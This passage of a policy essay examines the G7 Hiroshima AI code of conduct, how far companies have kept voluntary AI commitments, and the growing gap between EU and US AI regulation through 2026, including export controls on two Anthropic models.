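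Reputation has better support, partly from companies themselves. Salesforce, an American software company that has reported in both years, presents its participation as a commercial strength in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, an article on the OECD's site, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. Reputation can reward good conduct only if outsiders can tell it from bad conduct, and Bogen and colleagues doubt they can while the reports remain so hard to compare.

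The White House commitments offer a test of voluntary pledges, because companies made them publicly, to a powerful government, and faced no legal penalties for breaking them. Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024 on 30 indicators. A company got one point for an indicator if its own public documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise.

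The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had joined only five months before the cut-off. The average score for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't prove that the company broke its commitment. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep their security measures for model weights private. Some of the companies largely did not develop models, so that commitment hardly applied to them. OpenAI's high score is just as hard to interpret, because the company might have done the same things without any commitment.

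Even so, the results give only limited support to the argument from reputation. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all under heavy public scrutiny. Concern for their reputations may well have motivated them, or they may have had more staff to write and publish documents. It did not lead the other ten companies to show that they had kept their promises, even though they had made them to the White House. A G7 code with no signatories and a lower public profile is unlikely to do better on reputation alone.

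Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which included no means of monitoring them. They recommend that companies publish a report that the public can verify soon after making such commitments. The G7's Reporting Framework provides for reports but not for verifying them.

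## Whether shared wording hides a widening EU-US difference

Even if audits confirmed that every company followed the G7 code, the EU and the United States could still disagree about what its words mean. Both endorsed the code, but they use some of its central terms differently, and those terms are loose enough that neither side had to change a policy before endorsing them. On this argument, the shared text is weak evidence of shared policy, because a government that wanted strict AI laws and one that wanted none could both have signed it.

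### A hiring tool under two meanings of "risk-based"

In his CSIS commentary, Habuka illustrated the EU's legal classes with social scoring by governments (unacceptable risk) and critical infrastructure (high risk). To see how these classes differ from NIST's estimates of harm, suppose an American company sells software that reads CVs, ranks the applicants and recommends whom to interview.

In the EU, the company starts with the tool's purpose. An annex to the AI Act lists software for recruiting or selecting people, including software that filters applications, so the tool is high-risk before any testing and would remain so even if tests showed it was fairer than human recruiters. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people, and ranking applicants from their personal data would normally count as profiling. The company must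 then check its training data for bias, keep technical documentation, design the tool so that a person can oversee it, and assess its conformity with the Act before selling it.

Under NIST's framework, the company starts with the tool's effects. Suppose it finds that the tool wrongly rejects 2% of qualified men and 5% of qualified women. The company weighs this against its own risk tolerance, which NIST leaves it to set. It might rate the risk high if employers use the tool to reject applicants automatically, and much lower if a recruiter reads every CV and uses the ranking only to decide which to read first. An improved version of the tool could move from high risk to low. The framework is voluntary, but American discrimination law applies whatever the company concludes.

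Two officials could therefore agree that hiring software needs a risk-based approach while one meant a legal status and the other a measurement. Habuka thought their shared meaning might be little more than the general principle that regulation should be necessary and proportional.

The contrast is smaller once the company knows its EU class. The AI Act also defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and providers of high-risk systems must estimate and reduce their risks, so the company could reuse much of its NIST work in Europe. The Act also depends less on purpose when it regulates general-purpose AI models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the provider must then assess and reduce the risks, which is much closer to NIST's method. The two meanings of "risk-based" therefore differ most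 for products like hiring software, which the G7 code hardly addresses because it concerns the most advanced AI systems.

### Agreement on adjectives

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick made a more general version of the argument in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They noted that the G7, the OECD, UNESCO, the G20, China's foreign ministry and the participants in Britain's AI Safety Summit had all used the same adjectives, such as "trustworthy", "transparent" and "fair". They wrote that this "unanimity on the surface" hid how differently governments were already regulating AI. They saw the same division in older disputes about the internet. The United States had followed a "market-driven" model, deferring to private companies for the sake of free speech and innovation. The EU's "rights-driven" model used more regulation to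 protect privacy and other rights, and China's model was "state-driven".

That passage covers China as well as the West, so it is not a verdict on the G7 code. Klein and Patrick were more hopeful about the G7. They expected AI governance to become a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge, in which a small group of democracies could set higher standards than the UN. They suggested that the G7 create a body to assess how countries implement the code, citing the Financial Action Task Force as a precedent. The Reporting Framework doesn't do this, because it covers companies and not governments. Such a body would also have needed a new text to work from, because the code contains actions for developers and almost none for states.

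Roberts, Hine and colleagues criticise the G7 more directly in *Global AI governance* (*International Affairs*, 2024). They write that the EU preferred new regulation and the United States a more laissez-faire approach, which led to disagreement in bodies such as the G7 over which international instruments to develop. As a result, they argue, governments could agree only on "high-level interventions which have had limited success". But their source for the dispute in the G7 is a CIGI article of 1 May 2023, published before the Hiroshima summit, so it cannot show how the members negotiated the code. Their example of a principle that fits opposed policies comes from the G20, whose members all support fairness in AI. Yet China permits facial recognition that identifies ethnicity, while the EU, in their somewhat simplified account, bans facial recognition.

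Roberts and colleagues' explanation of why cooperation stays weak has held up better. Governments see AI as a source of economic and military advantage, and no authority can enforce their promises to each other, so each has reason to doubt that the others will keep them. Institutions could reduce this distrust, but many have overlapping mandates, and governments and companies can pick whichever suits them. Roberts and colleagues proposed strengthening the existing institutions instead of creating a central one, with the OECD supplying common indicators and measurements for the time being. They considered the distrust most serious between the United States and China, but by June 2026 it had also become a problem between the United States and its allies.

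### "Binding" and "voluntary" since January 2025

President Biden's executive order required developers of the largest AI models to report their safety test results to the federal government, so the usual summary in 2023, that the EU had binding rules and the United States voluntary ones, was not quite exact. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and three days later signed one that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy.

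Nobody had to amend the G7 code as a result. In May 2026 the United States joined the other G7 members' digital ministers in commending the revised Reporting Framework (G7, 2026). Two administrations with opposite views on AI regulation have therefore supported the same process, which is good evidence that it constrains governments very little. Defenders could fairly call this resilience, but it also means that a government's support for the code does not show its policy on AI regulation.

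The EU has moved too, mostly towards fewer or later duties. In 2025 it withdrew a proposed AI liability directive. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU has since postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties by 16 months, although the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. The company with the hiring tool so has until December 2027 to comply. The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025.

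American states have passed binding laws on the most advanced models. California's, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York adopted a similar law that December. These laws resemble the EU's rules for the most capable models more closely than anything the federal government has adopted. The law has therefore partly converged, but nothing suggests that the G7 code caused this. The state laws may not last, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

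Federal policy became harder to classify in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues report that the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. Ten days later the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, the government was concerned about a reported jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and Anthropic disabled both models worldwide to comply.

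Accounts differ on what the government had demanded. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, writes that it ordered Anthropic to suspend the models. Euronews (2026) reports that it decided to block foreign nationals from using them. The second account fits export controls better, and would mean that Anthropic shut the models down worldwide to comply.

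By then each side had a mixture of rules:

| | Binding | Voluntary or postponed |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Duties for general-purpose AI models; transparency rules | EU code of practice; high-risk duties, postponed |
| United States | State laws on advanced models; federal export controls | NIST's framework; access for the government before release |

The EU publishes its duties in advance, while US federal officials can restrict a model at short notice on security grounds. This difference is more important than the contrast between binding EU rules and voluntary US ones, which no longer describes the two systems well. A developer can prepare for EU duties with tests and documents, but Anthropic could not have learned how to avoid the order of 12 June by following the G7 code.

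The new federal arrangements also make recognition harder. In the red-teaming example, a European regulator would need an American agency whose testing it could examine. A centre at NIST had agreed with five leading developers to evaluate models before release. But the order of 2 June gives the leading roles to the Treasury and two security agencies, leaves NIST as a consultant, and classifies the process for deciding which models are covered. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether this process would connect with the centre's evaluations.

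### Two readings of Kananaskis

At their June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the G7 leaders failed to agree on a general communiqué but adopted a statement on AI. Federica Marconi, a research fellow at the Istituto Affari Internazionali in Rome, saw a "digital exception" to the discord and, in *Taking Stock of Canada's 2025 G7 Presidency in the Digital Domain* (2025), credited Canada with "rare digital-policy convergence". Two analysts at RAND Europe took nearly the opposite view in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025).

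They judged the same document by different standards. Marconi notes that the leaders agreed on two technology texts, one on AI and one on quantum technologies. She also matches the AI statement to requests from two business groups in six areas, including AI in public services, help for small firms, data flows and energy. This shows that the leaders agreed with each other, and largely with industry, that more organisations should use AI.

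Shamir and Khullar looked for cooperation on the safety of the most advanced models and found little. They wanted joint research on evaluating models, coordinated disclosure by companies that built on the G7 code, and shared intelligence about attacks that use AI. The G7 leaders (2025) mentioned the Hiroshima process only in an annex, as a way to build trust so that small firms could adopt AI and reassure their customers.

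Convergence on adoption was relatively easy because EU and American law had never differed over whether a small firm should use AI. The missed opportunity for joint work on evaluation matters more for bridging, since that work could have produced the common testing methods that recognition requires. This doesn't show that the legal gap had widened. Shamir and Khullar list retreats from regulation on both sides of the Atlantic, and if the United States drops a rule while the EU postpones one, the distance between them may stay the same.

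### Évian and the wish for independence

Governments can agree on a text by leaving out whatever divides them, as well as by choosing vague words. At Évian in June 2026, the leaders adopted nine declarations. None was devoted to AI in general, and none mentioned the Hiroshima process. According to Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026), France had structured the agenda to avoid subjects on which the United States would not engage, including broad rules for digital technology. The ministers had done something similar in May. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection AI energy impact* (2026) reported that the environmental impact of AI was a sticking point with the United States, so the ministers covered it only in terms of energy consumption. Their declaration also mentions natural resources, but not climate change or emissions.

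In their call on protecting minors online, the G7 leaders at Évian said that research and policymaking benefit from common standards for assessing AI models, with the stated purpose of evaluating "impact on minors' safety". Bitter describes this as a unanimous agreement to share data and to use impartial evaluations and common standards. Such an agreement would be a real step towards recognition, but the leaders' statement concerns only one kind of harm and doesn't commit anyone to a common method for testing advanced models.

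Tanner and colleagues also read more into the call than its wording supports. They describe a movement from separate national rules towards a "harmonized, interoperable framework", although the leaders repeatedly deferred to national circumstances and legal frameworks. The one reference to interoperability concerns technology for tracing where content came from, and is qualified by "when feasible".

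The G7 leaders addressed advanced AI mainly in one paragraph of their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the technology's risks and opportunities, and an existing group of cybersecurity experts to improve information sharing "as appropriate".

More ambitious ideas came up at a lunch with company leaders on the last day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards, according to The Next Web, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead one. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum to set standards for testing. Wheeler wanted the G7 to accept this offer and make it enforceable. An OpenAI executive hoped that agreed standards would help secure "continued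 access to the frontier models", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

These proposals gave common standards a new purpose. In 2023 the standards mainly offered a benefit to companies, which might avoid duplicate compliance work. After the order of 12 June, allied governments had their own reason to want them, because meeting them might protect their access to American models. That could make the allies more willing to accept American testing methods, but it gives the United States no obvious reason to accept European ones. One-way recognition would help American developers in Europe without helping European developers in the United States.

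Bitter, who writes for the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, argues that the other members want both cooperation with the United States and independence from it. France invited AI companies from every G7 country to the lunch, including Mistral, Cohere and Japan's Sakana AI, and he takes this as a sign that nobody wanted to depend on American firms. He also cites public programmes such as the EU's InvestAI, announced in February 2025, and PROQCIMA, a French quantum-computing programme that began in 2024. Both predate the June order, so they show an older wish for independence rather than a reaction to it. Bitter leaves open whether the members can pursue both aims for long.

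The cooperative side has made some progress since. After the summit, Macron announced plans for a platform where democracies would set common standards for advanced AI, and said ministers would meet in September to finish the work (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, 2026). In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The same month, Canada's AI minister said he had discussed an international AI safety organisation with his G7 counterparts (Karadeglija, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026).

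The G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October, and France issued a statement as chair. According to a Japanese news report, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), the statement called for converging approaches to identifying risks and sharing incident information, and named the Reporting Framework among the existing work that members could use. It mentioned a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work only as an option. A chair's statement also commits members less than a joint declaration would.

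### Whether the G7 hid anything

Defenders of the Hiroshima process can reply that the G7 hid nothing, since it stated in both the 2023 communiqué and the preamble to the code that members' policies might differ.

This is a good answer to a charge of deception, but it does not make the signatures more informative, because a government that reserves the right to its own approach has promised no particular policy. The warning was also incomplete, since the leaders said that the instruments would vary but not that "risk-based", a term they all used, already had different meanings in EU law and American guidance. In May 2026 G7 ministers were still planning talks to improve "mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks". They were openly admitting the problem Habuka had described three years earlier, and the need for such talks suggests that the members had done little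 about it.

The reply fits the disagreements of 2023 better than those of 2026. When the leaders wrote their warning, they differed over how strictly to regulate companies, and each member could set its own rules without much harm to the others. Export controls on a model that allies already use do more harm to other members. The code has no provision on when one member may cut off another's access, so the reservation about national approaches gave the allies no protection.
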